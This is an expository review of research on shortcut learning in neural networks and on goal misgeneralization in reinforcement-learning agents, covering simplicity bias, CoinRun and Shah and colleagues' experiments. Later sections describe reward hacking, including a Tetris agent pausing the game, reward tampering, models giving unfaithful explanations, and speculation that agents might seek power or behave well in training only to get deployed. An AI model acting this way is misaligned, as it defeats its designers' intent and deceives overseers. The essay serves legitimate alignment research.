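A shortcut that every run learns would give the opposite result. If 50 networks all sort stars and moons by position, they all score 50 per cent on moved objects and the spread is close to zero. The data are underspecified, because shape and position fit equally well, but the training procedure isn't, because it returns the same rule every time. Agreement between seeds is therefore not evidence that a model is sound. The two problems also call for different responses. If different seeds produce different rules, a developer can run the stress test on many copies and keep the best, but if they all produce the same wrong rule,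 no copy is better than the others and the developer has to change the data or the training procedure.

### Simplicity bias

If several rules fit the data and every run learns the same one, something in the training must favor it. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) tested whether networks tend to learn the simplest rule, and how strongly. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues made artificial examples, each a list of 50 numbers, any one of which was enough to determine the label.

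The numbers differed in how complicated a rule they needed. For one of them, all the positive examples lay above zero and the negative ones below, so a single cut separated the classes. For each of the other 49, the positive and negative examples lay in five alternating bands, which took four cuts to separate. Shah and colleagues defined a feature's simplicity as the smallest number of straight pieces in a boundary that classifies as well as possible with that feature alone, which makes the first number simpler than the other 49.

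Shuffling a feature's values between examples breaks the feature's link to the label, which shows whether a trained network used it. Shuffling the one simple feature reduced the network's accuracy to chance, while shuffling all 49 complex features changed neither its accuracy nor its confidence. The networks could learn the complex features, since they reached 100 per cent accuracy when the simple one was missing. In another run, the network relied on a single simple feature rather than on 249 complex ones.

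The result also held for images. Shah and colleagues put a handwritten 0 above photographs of cars for one class and a handwritten 1 above photographs of trucks for the other. Four well-known image networks relied entirely on the digit, although one of them, GoogLeNet, could tell cars from trucks with 95.4 per cent accuracy when given only the photographs.

In their most surprising experiment, the simple feature was less accurate than the complex ones. They placed a tenth of the examples in a narrow zone where the simple number did not indicate the class, so a rule that used only this number could get at most 90 + 10/2 = 95 per cent right. A rule that used any one of the complex numbers, each now with seven bands, could still get 100 per cent right. The networks still used the simple number and scored about 94 to 95 per cent. Their preference for the simple feature therefore held even when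 it lowered i.i.d. accuracy, not only when the rules were equally good. A wide search over training settings did not help.

Shah and colleagues' work is also the best argument for counting adversarial examples as the same problem. An attacker has to change many features at once to fool a rule that averages all 50, but only one to fool a network that relies on a single feature. When the researchers looked for a single small alteration that would fool the digit-and-vehicle network on many pictures, 99.3 per cent of the alteration fell on the digit. The network's bias toward simple features therefore produced both a shortcut and an adversarial weakness. Shah and colleagues say that this is only a conjecture for real photographs. Ilyas and colleagues identified their faint patterns by how easily an attacker can reverse them, and a pattern that is easy to reverse may not be simple.

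### Can anyone measure "easy" independently?

Shah and colleagues measured how simple a rule was before they trained anything, by counting the straight cuts it needs to separate the classes. This avoids the circular argument that a rule is easy because networks learn it. They also proved, for a simplified dataset and a network with one hidden layer, that training barely moves the weights on the complex feature from their random starting values.

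Shah and colleagues' count of straight pieces works only when someone has built the data and knows its features. Nobody can say how many pieces it takes to separate green meadows from beige deserts, or one hospital's X-rays from another's. Even for the digits and vehicles, Shah and colleagues relied on an analogy with the artificial data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (*Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, 2023) note that earlier studies used partly artificial data because the field had no general and rigorous definition of a feature. They supply one, but only for networks with one hidden layer. When Shah and colleagues extend their explanation to real failures, they assume that spurious features tend to be simple, which they call a hypothesis.

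Another way to avoid the circularity is to train a network on each cue separately, record how well it learns, and then predict which cue it will prefer when both are present. This can be done with real pictures, and the prediction can be wrong, as it arguably was for texture. In Hermann and colleagues' letter test, shape was no harder to learn than texture, yet the same network designs preferred texture in photographs, partly because of random cropping.

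Cropping may make shape harder to learn, which would make texture the easier cue under that training procedure. But then how easy a cue is to learn depends on the whole procedure, not the cue alone, so "the model learned an easier rule" is a prediction that researchers have to test for each procedure. They have tested it well on artificial data, but there is much less evidence for X-rays or job applications.

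### Correlation without cause, and cause without correlation

Statisticians would ask a different question, about whether the cue causes the label. Two papers on language show how much depends on the answer.

In *Competency Problems*, Gardner and colleagues propose a strict rule for tasks that require understanding language. No single word should carry any information about the label by itself, because context can always reverse its meaning. With two equally common labels, this means

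p(label | word) = 0.5 for every word

"Amazing" is more common in positive film reviews than in negative ones. Gardner and colleagues count even this correlation as spurious, because a competent reader knows that the word can occur in a sarcastic or negated sentence. They admit that a program meant only to sort reviews would benefit from using it.

They also show why annotators can hardly avoid breaking the rule. Suppose that whenever a writer thinks of a negative review containing "amazing", they discard it with probability r and think of another review. Then

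p(positive | "amazing") = 1 / (2 − r)

If r is 0.2, the result is 1/1.8, or about 0.56. A bias this small would probably not be detectable in a dataset with 100 uses of the word, since the expected z-statistic is only 1.1. With 10,000 uses, it is 11. Collecting more data in the same way doesn't change the bias but makes it easier to detect, and a model can learn it too. Gardner and colleagues tested a model trained on SNLI by giving it a single word as its whole input. Strongly skewed words raised the probability of their usual label by 7.9 to 14.7 percentage points more than words with little skew did.

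Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies that a feature can correlate with the label without affecting it, or affect it without correlating with it. Suppose 40 per cent of his toy reviews praise pizza, 40 per cent criticise sushi, 10 per cent criticise pizza and 10 per cent praise sushi. A review that mentions pizza is then positive four times out of five, but replacing "pizza" with "sushi" in a review doesn't change whether it is positive or negative.

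Four other reviews, all equally common, show the reverse:

| Review | Sentiment |
|---|---|
| The pizza was delicious | positive |
| The pizza was not delicious | negative |
| The pizza was disappointing | negative |
| The pizza was not disappointing | positive |

"Not" and "delicious" each occur once in a positive review and once in a negative one, so both satisfy the rule in *Competency Problems* that no single word should correlate with the label. But adding or removing "not" reverses the sentiment every time.

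Eisenstein recommends focusing on cues that correlate with the label but can be changed without changing the right answer. The hospital's metal token is one such cue, because moving it does nothing to the patient's lungs. The faint pixel patterns also qualify, because the picture still shows a dog when they change. The word "nobody" in SNLI doesn't, since replacing it with "somebody" often changes the right answer. The model's mistake there is using the word without checking the premise. Eisenstein notes that neither approach can identify negation as the suspicious part of a sentence, although negation was among the cues that first drew attention to artifacts.

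Hiring is the hardest case, because if the label is the recruiters' decision, changing an applicant's gender would have changed the label. In that case gender is a cause of the label, so the correlation between them isn't spurious in the statistical sense. It is spurious only if the label is supposed to be the applicant's suitability. Eisenstein concludes that spuriousness can't be usefully defined without knowledge of the task. The hiring case supports this, because no one can tell from the data which label the company had in mind.

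### Four grounds for objecting to a cue

If causation doesn't settle which cues are objectionable, researchers must be using other standards. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, surveyed the literature to find out what these are. Their search for terms such as "spurious correlation" and "shortcut" returned 713 papers. They drew 200 at random, discarded the irrelevant and low-quality ones, and kept 49. They then added 16 frequently cited works, which gave 65 to analyse. Both authors read and coded every paper, and they settled on four standards, which they call frames:

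| Frame | A model should use only correlations that |
|---|---|
| Relevance | bear on the task |
| Generalizability | hold for unseen data |
| Human-likeness | a person would use for the same task |
| Harmfulness | do no social or ethical harm |

Bell and Wang quote the 2020 perspective under two of these standards, generalizability and human-likeness. Under the first, they quote Geirhos and colleagues' demand that models "transfer to more challenging testing conditions", and under the second, their objection that a rule based on texture fails to capture object recognition as people understand it. The two standards can conflict, since a texture rule that worked on every photograph, sketch and painting would generalize well but still not be human-like. Geirhos and colleagues' formal definition uses only test results, so generalizability is their official standard, but some of their examples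 are persuasive because of the comparison with people.

Each frame requires the researcher to make a choice. No rule can generalize to every possible distribution, because some distributions reverse whatever correlation the rule uses, so the researcher has to choose which distributions matter. Relevance depends on which labels are available. A photograph of an angler holding a tench shows a person as much as a fish, but ImageNet has a class for tench and none for anglers. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, 95 per cent of the people with blond hair are women. Researchers treat predicting hair colour from gender as spurious because gender is a sensitive attribute, although Bell and Wang doubt that this correlation does much harm.

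Bell and Wang apply all four frames to the pneumonia study, using the common simplified account in which the model detected the metal token. The four objections are that the token has nothing to do with pneumonia, that relying on it fails at other hospitals, that no doctor would use it, and that patients could be harmed. When all four objections lead to the same conclusion, it makes little difference which one a researcher has in mind.

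The hiring tool's preference for men and image classifiers' reliance on texture are both called shortcuts, but for nearly opposite reasons. The preference for men was harmful and had no bearing on suitability, but it would have generalized well to later decisions by the same recruiters, and it was human-like because it came from people. Relying on texture is harmless in most uses and arguably relevant to the task, but it is unlike human vision. Researchers often group faults by their cause and not by why people object to them, as doctors do with infections, but that doesn't justify the shared name here because the two faults have different causes.

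### Removing one shortcut at a time

If one remedy worked for different kinds of shortcut learning, that would be a strong practical reason to group them under one name, even if they had several causes. There has been some success, for example with group DRO, which applies the same formula to pictures and sentence pairs. But most such tests involve a single known shortcut, and real pictures often contain several.

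*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduced UrbanCars, a dataset with two shortcuts. The task is to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country vehicles, such as trucks. In the training set, 95 per cent of the vehicles appear against a matching background, such as an alley or a forest road. Independently, 95 per cent appear beside a matching object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. Both cues match in 90.25 per cent of the pictures, and neither matches in 0.25 per cent.

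The table shows how many percentage points each method's accuracy fell below its own i.i.d. score when one or both cues were mismatched. EIIL estimates which pictures follow a shortcut by examining a network after brief ordinary training, here one or two passes through the data.

| Method | Background mismatched | Object mismatched | Both mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
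| EIIL, one pass | 4.2 | 24.7 | 44.9 |
| EIIL, two passes | 21.5 | 6.8 | 49.6 |
| Group DRO, background labels | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO, object labels | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO, both sets of labels | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

With ordinary training, accuracy fell from 97.6 to 28.4 per cent when both cues were mismatched. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the network was mostly following the cues to the wrong answer, as BERT did on HANS. Methods that dealt with one cue made the network depend more on the other.

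The two EIIL rows show how this happens. After one pass, the network's answers matched the background in 82.6 per cent of validation pictures, so EIIL detected the background shortcut and suppressed it. After two passes, the network relied about equally on both cues, and EIIL suppressed the object instead. The result of a method that identifies "the" shortcut by what a network learns first therefore depends on when in training the method is applied.

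Still, the last column is more encouraging than the paper's title suggests. When both cues were mismatched, every method lost less accuracy than ordinary training, including those that lost more when only one cue was mismatched. Group DRO with both sets of labels did much better still, although its i.i.d. accuracy fell from 97.6 to 91.6 per cent.

Li and colleagues found a similar trade-off in ImageNet, though the evidence is weaker. Many training pictures of cardboard cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters. When the researchers put a transparent watermark on all the test pictures, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.1 to 49.4 per cent, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. They then retrained only the last layer of such a network, using repainted pictures to reduce its reliance on texture. The boost that a watermark gave to cartons grew from 30 to 36 points. But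 ImageNet has only 50 validation pictures per class, so six points is three pictures. Several of the other increases they report are just as small.

A remedy called Last Layer Ensemble reduced both shortcuts in UrbanCars. It trains a separate final layer for each kind of alteration, such as a swapped background or a repainted surface, and another classifier sets each layer's weight for a new picture. The method doesn't require labels showing which training pictures contain a shortcut, but someone has to list the kinds of shortcut in advance and devise an alteration for each. It would have no layer for an unknown cue, such as a difference between the X-ray machines in two departments of one hospital.

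Remedies therefore transfer between fields only as general methods. Medical researchers can borrow group DRO or the idea of altering a cue from vision research, but they have to identify the shortcut cues in their own data. The shared name helps them find these methods, even if the failures have different causes. The name is harmful if it leads someone to expect that a method tested on Waterbirds will handle whatever shortcuts their own data contains.

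### Measuring a dataset before training

A measure that works on any dataset would be another thing for the fields to share. Halder, Hamman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Formalizing Spuriousness of Biased Datasets Using Partial Information Decomposition*, propose one that needs no trained model. They divide the features into core and spurious ones and split the information about the label into four parts:

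| Part | Where the information is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unique to the core features | only in the intended cue | shape, when the background is random |
| Unique to the spurious features | only in the unintended cue | the hospital, when the X-ray is ambiguous |
| Redundant | in either cue alone | shape and position of the stars and moons |
| Synergistic | only in both cues together | "not" and "delicious" in the four pizza reviews |

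The examples are constructed to fit the decomposition, but they show that it usefully separates different cases that "shortcut" covers. If the information is redundant, either cue is enough and the choice depends on the learner. If some of the information is unique to the spurious features, the best i.i.d. score requires using them, so the failure comes from the task itself.

Halder and colleagues combine these quantities into one measure of how spurious a dataset is. On six benchmark datasets, it agreed with results from trained models, such as worst-group accuracy. The measure describes only the data, so it leaves out the network's bias toward certain features, which decided the outcome in Shah and colleagues' experiments. It also assumes that features have already been divided into core and spurious, and researchers dispute which of these texture is.

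## From shortcuts in classifiers to goal misgeneralization in agents

Most of the models discussed so far only label inputs, but an agent takes a series of actions that change its surroundings, so a misleading cue can lead to many wrong actions. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, were writing about this problem before the 2020 perspective appeared. They now call one form of it goal misgeneralization, in which the agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal other than the intended one.

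### Doors, brake lights and Tetris

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) discussed networks that search for actions that serve some objective. Training favours a network because it earns a high reward, but the network's objective may only coincide with that reward. In one version of this, which the paper called proxy alignment, the network pursues something that went along with the reward during training. In the paper's toy example, an agent gets a reward for reaching the door of a maze, and every door in its training mazes is red, so going to the door and going to something red earn the same reward. If the doors are later blue and other objects are red, the agent may navigate expertly to a red object that isn't a door.

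The colour of the doors is a shortcut opportunity, like the setting in the cats and dogs example. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) credits Paul Christiano with drawing a similar distinction earlier, in 2018, between benign and malign failures. A failure is benign if the agent stops behaving capably when its situation changes, and malign if it behaves capably in pursuit of an unintended objective.

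A related problem arises in imitation learning, which trains an agent to copy an expert's actions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a driving system that learns from recordings showing a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The system can match the recorded driver by braking when the light is on, but on the road it will not brake for a pedestrian, because the light comes on only after someone has braked. Covering the light in the recordings may make the system a better driver, even though it then has less information. This mistake is called causal confusion because the system treats an effect of the expert's action as its cause. Testing on more recordings like these would not reveal the mistake, since the light comes on every time the driver brakes.

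Geirhos and colleagues included agents in their survey. One of their examples is a program that was supposed to learn Tetris but instead paused the game so it could not lose. They described such loopholes in a reward as shortcuts and used the existing term "reward hacking" for exploiting them. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, define reward hacking as gaining high reward by exploiting a misspecified reward, one that doesn't match what its designer prefers.

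The Tetris example fits badly with the perspective's definition, in which a shortcut passes the i.i.d. test and fails an o.o.d. one. The program did the wrong thing in the same game it had trained on, and it scored well because the designers had written a poor scoring rule. The hiring tool had the same fault, except that its poor target was recruiters' decisions instead of a reward. The red-door example is much closer to the stars and moons, because the reward for reaching a door is exactly what the designers intended.

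### Running past the coin

The best-known experiment on goal misgeneralization uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character gets past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. A program generates the levels, so researchers can train an agent on some and test it on new ones. In the ordinary game, the coin is always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained agents on 100,000 of these levels for 200 million time steps, then tested them on levels with the coin somewhere else.

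The agent usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. It could still play the game, since it dealt with the obstacles and enemies on the way. Its only reward had been for collecting the coin, but it had learned to go to the end of the level. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses the experiment to show that an agent can learn the wrong goal even when the reward is correct.

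The two rules earn the same reward as long as the coin never moves. Langosco and colleagues therefore also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in a small share of the levels. They reported that a share of 2 per cent greatly improved the agent's behaviour, while Abdel Sadek and colleagues make the stronger claim that it prevented the failure. Nobody tried a smaller share in CoinRun at the time. In a set of 100,000 levels, 2 per cent is 2,000 levels, and an agent that ignored the coin in all of them would miss at most 2 per cent of the available reward. So an easily overlooked difference in score was enough to change what the agent learned. In MultiNLI, by contrast, less than 0.1 per cent of the training pairs contradicted the word-overlap rule, and BERT still learned the rule.

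In another of their games, the agent walked through mazes collecting keys, which it could spend on opening chests, and only the chests gave a reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. The agent routinely went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless and the detour delayed its reward. Keys are a different kind of proxy from the wall in CoinRun, because they are a real means to the reward, while the wall merely stands next to the coin.

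### Three ways to fail at one game

An agent can fail at CoinRun in other ways that need different remedies. If the designers had rewarded distance travelled to the right, expecting this to lead the agent to the coin, an agent that ran past a misplaced coin would be doing what it was rewarded for. New levels could also confuse an agent so badly that it stood still or fell into a pit.

| What went wrong | Reward as written | Behaviour when the coin moves | Reward earned |
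|---|---|---|---|
| The agent learned the wrong goal | for touching the coin | runs skilfully past it to the end | low |
| The designers wrote the wrong reward | for distance to the right | runs skilfully past it to the end | high |
| The agent lost its ability | for touching the coin | gets stuck or falls | low |

Someone watching only the screen could not tell whether the agent had learned the wrong goal or been given the wrong reward, but they could tell by checking the reward counter. Moving the coin around during training helps an agent that has learned the wrong goal, because it then loses some reward by running to the end. An agent rewarded for distance would still run past the coin in any level, so it needs a new reward instead.

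Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) give a real example of the loss of ability in *Goal Misgeneralization*. (Rohin Shah, who led the work at DeepMind, is not the Shah of the simplicity bias experiments.) Their agent had learned to navigate a simulated landscape with obstacles. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent.

Real cases can combine these faults. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* points out that designers may write an imperfect goal that the agent then also generalizes badly. It adds that reward tampering, where an agent interferes with the process that delivers its reward, can be seen as a kind of goal misgeneralization. Ngo and colleagues explain how this could happen even with a perfect reward function. Whatever the designers reward, high reward always comes with a high number in the record, so the recorded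 number is a proxy that an agent could learn to pursue under any reward function.

### Who cited whom

Shortcut learning and goal misgeneralization are very similar ideas, but the citations suggest that researchers developed them separately and connected them later.

The CoinRun paper first appeared in 2021, a year after the preprint of the perspective, and called the problem a failure of "objective robustness". It named the work by Hubinger and colleagues on learned optimization as its main inspiration and did not cite the perspective. The 2022 version, which renamed the problem "goal misgeneralization", cites the perspective on two pages, along with the paper on underspecification by D'Amour and colleagues. The game with keys and chests goes back to a proposal that Matthew Barnett posted on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, in September 2019, before the perspective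 appeared.

The other two papers show even less sign of influence. Shah and colleagues credit Hubinger's group and Langosco's with the idea that a system can pursue an unintended goal despite a correct specification, and present their own definition as a more general version of what those groups proposed. Ngo and colleagues cite CoinRun and the paper from Shah's group, but the current version of their paper does not include the perspective in its reference list. They attribute goal misgeneralization to spurious correlations between rewards and features of the environment, which they also call "observational overfitting".

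The two lines of research did have common sources. The 2021 version of the CoinRun paper already cited Torralba and Efros, Beery and colleagues, Ilyas and colleagues, and Arjovsky and colleagues, and said that models generalize badly because they learn spurious correlations. It therefore cited much of the evidence behind the perspective without using the perspective's vocabulary. Ngo and colleagues also cite a 2019 study of annotator bias in language datasets, in a passage about agents that exploit the blind spots of the people who rate them. There is also a personal link through David Krueger, who joined the CoinRun project for the 2022 version and had earlier written a paper on out-of-distribution generalization with Jacobsen, the perspective's second author. That may be how the perspective reached the reference list, but the citations can't confirm it.

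Shortcut learning and goal misgeneralization were mostly discovered in parallel, and the connection was acknowledged afterwards. Alignment researchers had the central idea by 2019 and based their experiments on their own discussions. By 2025 the connection was familiar enough for Abdel Sadek and colleagues to introduce goal misgeneralization by comparing it with shortcut learning.

### When behaviour counts as a goal

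To say that an agent learned the wrong goal, researchers need some way of deciding that it has a goal at all. Shah and colleagues do this without looking inside the model, using two definitions:

- A model is capable of a task if someone can tune it to do the task well quickly, compared with training a model from scratch.
- Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if one can view the behaviour as doing some task well, without any further tuning.

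Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in a new situation, a model has the capabilities that the intended goal requires but behaves in a way that is inconsistent with that goal and consistent with some other goal. The definition does not require the model to represent a goal internally or have any "desire" to pursue it.

One of their examples is an agent that has to visit coloured spheres in an order it doesn't know at the start. During training, a partner visits the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learns to follow it. The researchers then replaced the partner with one that always visits the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed this partner too and was penalised repeatedly, even though it could observe its own reward and so had the information it needed to stop following and try other orders.

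In a simpler game, an agent earns rewards for collecting apples and loses reward when monsters catch it. It can also pick up shields, which protect it but earn nothing. An agent trained on 25-step episodes nearly always had monsters around, so collecting shields was useful. In 200-step episodes, agents often destroy all the monsters early, but this agent kept collecting shields afterward at the expense of apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes. The 25-step training did contain evidence about the right goal, since the agent was sometimes rewarded for collecting apples and never for collecting shields. But an agent that always preferred shields would still have scored well in 25 steps, so there was little pressure to learn the difference.

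One example uses a language model and involves no reward. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, ten sample dialogues in which a computer evaluates an expression with exactly two unknowns, such as x + y − 3, after asking the user for their values. Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns. When there were none, as in 6 + 2, it often asked a pointless question like "What's 6?" before answering, although its instructions were to give the value once all the variables were known. This behaviour was consistent with the goal of asking at least one question.

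### Whether this is shortcut learning in agents

The CoinRun agent closely fits Geirhos and colleagues' definition of shortcut learning. It does well on new levels like those it trained on, an i.i.d. test, but fails when the coin is moved, an o.o.d. test that the intended rule would pass. Langosco and colleagues describe both shortcut learning and goal misgeneralization as competent misgeneralization, because in both cases the model does something well, but not what was intended.

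Nothing in the definitions used by Shah and colleagues requires an agent. When Geirhos and colleagues moved the stars and moons, their network was still good at reporting which diagonal the object was on. If a little extra training would have taught it to use shape, it meets all three conditions for goal misgeneralization. Yet few people would say that a three-layer network has the goal of reporting diagonals. Either goal misgeneralization is ordinary in classifiers, or the definition leaves out something that people mean by a goal.

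Abdel Sadek and colleagues write that goal misgeneralization is similar to shortcut learning but emphasizes shortcut reward functions instead of shortcut policies. A policy determines what an agent does in each situation, while a reward function determines which outcomes count as better. The difference matters when reaching the same outcome takes different actions. For example, a CoinRun agent might have learned a shortcut policy of only moving right and jumping when something is in the way. If someone put the end wall on the left, this agent would run away from it, while an agent that had learned to value reaching the wall would turn round.

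Both agents run right and miss the coin, so levels that differ only in the coin's position can't distinguish them. The keys and chests are better evidence for a learned goal, because the agent had to reach keys in mazes it had never seen, which no fixed sequence of moves could do. But a rule such as "step towards the nearest key" could be enough to produce this behavior.

Researchers have tried to look for goals more directly. The CoinRun team mapped which pixels most affected the agent's own estimate of its future reward. The end wall had a large effect and the coin had an occasional one, which suggests that the wall was more important to the agent but doesn't show that the coin was irrelevant. They also used a method called Agents and Devices, which tests whether a path through a grid is better explained by an agent heading for a particular place or by a device that reacts to what it observes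 by a fixed rule. If the path is much more probable under the first explanation, the method counts it as goal-directed. In their version, the device could observe only what kind of square was directly ahead. A device that observed the whole grid could imitate almost any path, so the result depends on how simple the device has to be.

The CoinRun failure is therefore a shortcut in the perspective's sense. Calling it a wrong goal also implies that the agent will find new routes to the wall when the old ones are blocked. Moving the coin doesn't test that claim, but other experiments could.

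### Why a competent failure is thought to be worse

A misclassified photograph is one wrong answer, but the agent that followed the wrong partner around the spheres collected large penalties, and its skill at getting past obstacles made the result worse. An agent that stood still or moved at random would usually have scored 0 or 1.

Ngo and colleagues extend this to agents that plan. Suppose an agent predicts the consequences of its actions with one learned model and rates those consequences with another. Better predictions make the agent more useful if its ratings are good, but more effective at reaching the wrong outcome if they are wrong. In the second case, the usual ways of improving generalization may do harm, which they would not do for a classifier that sometimes confuses cows with camels.

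An agent also changes the conditions it works in. Shah and colleagues trained one to chop trees that grow back faster when more are standing. At first it was so clumsy that chopping faster was always better. Once it became competent, it cut down nearly all the trees, and its reward stayed close to zero for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. In a version where trees could not grow back after the last one was gone, it cut them all down and could not recover.

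The arguments about very capable systems go well beyond these games. Ngo and colleagues note that many real tasks require an agent to acquire resources, so training on a wide range of tasks could consistently reinforce the goal of acquiring them. A system with such a goal might seek power over people, and might behave well during training only because doing so helps it get deployed. Ngo and colleagues call many of their concepts "abstract and informal".

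These researchers concede several points that support a sceptical view. The first version of the CoinRun paper said that its experiments prove such failures exist, but not that they will occur in problems people care about. Ngo and colleagues accept that training on more varied tasks would remove many spurious correlations, though they expect some to remain. They also say it is an open question how far current networks plan towards internal goals. If a network has only a collection of habits, as the CoinRun agent may have, it should become less effective as its situation differs more from its training, and comparing it to a determined planner would be wrong.

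Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope raised another objection in *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom* (2024). They were answering the argument that training is likely to produce a scheming system because so many different goals would lead a system to behave well in training. They replied that, by the same reasoning, neural networks should always overfit, since far more rules fit the training data and fail on new data than succeed on both. In practice, networks often generalize well. They are right that we can't predict which rule a network will learn by counting the rules that fit its training data, but the case for goal misgeneralization doesn't depend on counting. Researchers have observed agents learning the wrong rule, and the evidence on simplicity bias gives a reason to expect this when the wrong rule is the easier one. Researchers still disagree about whether anything similar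 happens in systems with much broader training, and how much harm it would do there.

### Searching for the levels that matter

Geirhos and colleagues had noted that adding variety to a simulation helps robots cope with the real world. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested how much variety is enough, and whether a training method can find the useful cases by itself. In their main example, a mouse gets a reward for reaching cheese in a maze. The cheese is nearly always in the top left corner, so "go to the corner" is a good proxy for "go to the cheese".

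Ordinary training maximises the average reward over a fixed mix of mazes. If the cheese is outside the corner in 1 per cent of them, and reaching it earns a reward of 1, a mouse that always goes to the corner averages about 0.99 and a perfect mouse averages 1. Training never reaches the exact optimum, and if it can stop anywhere within 0.01 of the best score, it can stop at the mouse that goes to the corner. The paper proves more generally that when the share of levels that distinguish the proxy from the goal is no larger than the margin of error in training, a policy that pursues the proxy can score within that margin.

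The proposed alternative is to minimise regret, the amount of reward that a policy misses in a given level:

regret = best possible reward in the level − reward the policy gets

An adversary chooses the mix of levels that maximizes the policy's regret, and training tries to minimize that worst-case regret. Against a mouse that always goes to the corner, the adversary would pick only mazes with the cheese elsewhere, and the regret would rise from 0.01 to nearly 1. Because the policy can see the whole level, a single policy could in principle be optimal in every one, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within 0.01 of that minimum therefore has a regret of at most 0.01 on any mix of these levels, including the mix it encounters in deployment.

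This is close to group DRO, except that nobody has to sort the levels into groups beforehand. Using regret instead of reward also matters, because some mazes have no path to the cheese. An adversary that selected only for low reward could fill the training with these mazes, and the mouse would learn nothing from them. Selecting for high regret avoids them, because no policy could do better and their regret is therefore zero.

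In practice the adversary is another imperfect program. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared ordinary training with two existing methods that replay the levels where regret seems highest. One of these methods also edits those levels to make similar ones. The researchers varied the share of revealing levels from 0.001 to 10 per cent in three games.

Ordinary training needed about 10 per cent of levels to be revealing in the corner game and in a version of keys and chests, but only about 1 per cent in a game where the cheese usually sat on a dish. The 2 per cent that worked in CoinRun is therefore not enough for every game. Both regret-based methods succeeded in the corner game with 1 per cent. The editing method succeeded in all three games at every share above zero tested, provided that it was given the best possible reward for each level.

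Designers of real systems seldom know that figure and have to estimate it. The researchers used the best result the agent had ever achieved on the level. This estimate worked badly with keys and chests, where the editing method did worse than ordinary training. An agent that wastes time on keys may never do well on a level with few chests. Its best result there is then poor, so its estimated regret is small, and the adversary skips the levels that would correct the agent.

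The method also assumes that the reward is right in the rare levels and that designers can train on such levels. It doesn't protect against reward hacking, because an adversary that measures regret with a badly written reward would train the agent to satisfy that reward more thoroughly. The editing method still worked without revealing levels to start from if its edits could move the cheese out of the corner, but someone must allow for that kind of edit in advance, as with Last Layer Ensemble.

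### Predicting which goal an agent will learn

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried to predict what an agent will pursue from its training history, rather than correct one wrong goal. Their agents moved through small mazes to reach an object with a particular shape and colour, such as a red cross. They trained twelve agents on one object each, then trained eight copies of each agent, each copy on a different further object. This gave 96 more agents, or 108 in total. They tested every agent in mazes with two objects, running each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects 100 times. Some of the objects had colours or shapes that no agent had seen in training.

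Nothing in the training told the agents how to choose between two objects, so their choices could have been erratic. To find out, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that

p(agent picks A over B) = σ(score of A − score of B)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If A scores 1 more than B, and B scores 1 more than C, the agent should pick A over B 73 per cent of the time and A over C 88 per cent of the time. Scores that they fitted to three quarters of the data predicted the more popular object in 89.73 per cent of the remaining pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The agents' preferences were therefore fairly consistent, even among objects that had never earned them a reward. That doesn't settle whether they had goals in a stronger sense, since a network that simply reacts more strongly to some shapes than to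 others would also produce consistent scores.

Shape usually influenced the choices more than colour did, and the cross was the most influential shape. This doesn't contradict the work on texture bias, because plain coloured symbols have no texture to compete with their outlines.

The order of training also mattered. Agents kept valuing features of their first object after training on a second one that lacked them. When the two objects shared a feature, the agents valued that feature more and learned much less about the second object's new features. For example, an agent that has learned to pursue red things may learn little about the shape of its next red target. This resembles the blocking effect in animals, which Geirhos and colleagues had compared with shortcut learning. Brown and Young also drew on theories of animal learning. Their method represents an agent by a few numbers, such as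 how much it values each feature, and simulates how training would change them. They report that it predicts preferences accurately, including after types of training not used to fit it.

These experiments are deliberately small, but they add to the CoinRun result. A test on the final task would show only that an agent reaches its latest target, not which goals it retains from an earlier stage of training. This matters because companies train today's most advanced AI systems in several stages.

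### The word "shortcut" in work on language models

Language models show both kinds of failure, because developers train them first on text and then with rewards. Ngo and colleagues describe models that learned to produce text that a learned reward function scored highly but human raters scored poorly. They call this reward hacking and attribute it to misspecification. They also cite experiments in which the correct answer in every earlier example was "A". The models then favoured "A" even when it was wrong, and gave plausible reasons that did not mention the pattern. The pattern is a shortcut opportunity in the sense used by Geirhos and colleagues, as obvious as the planted pixel that revealed the digit, but Ngo and colleagues call it a shallow heuristic.

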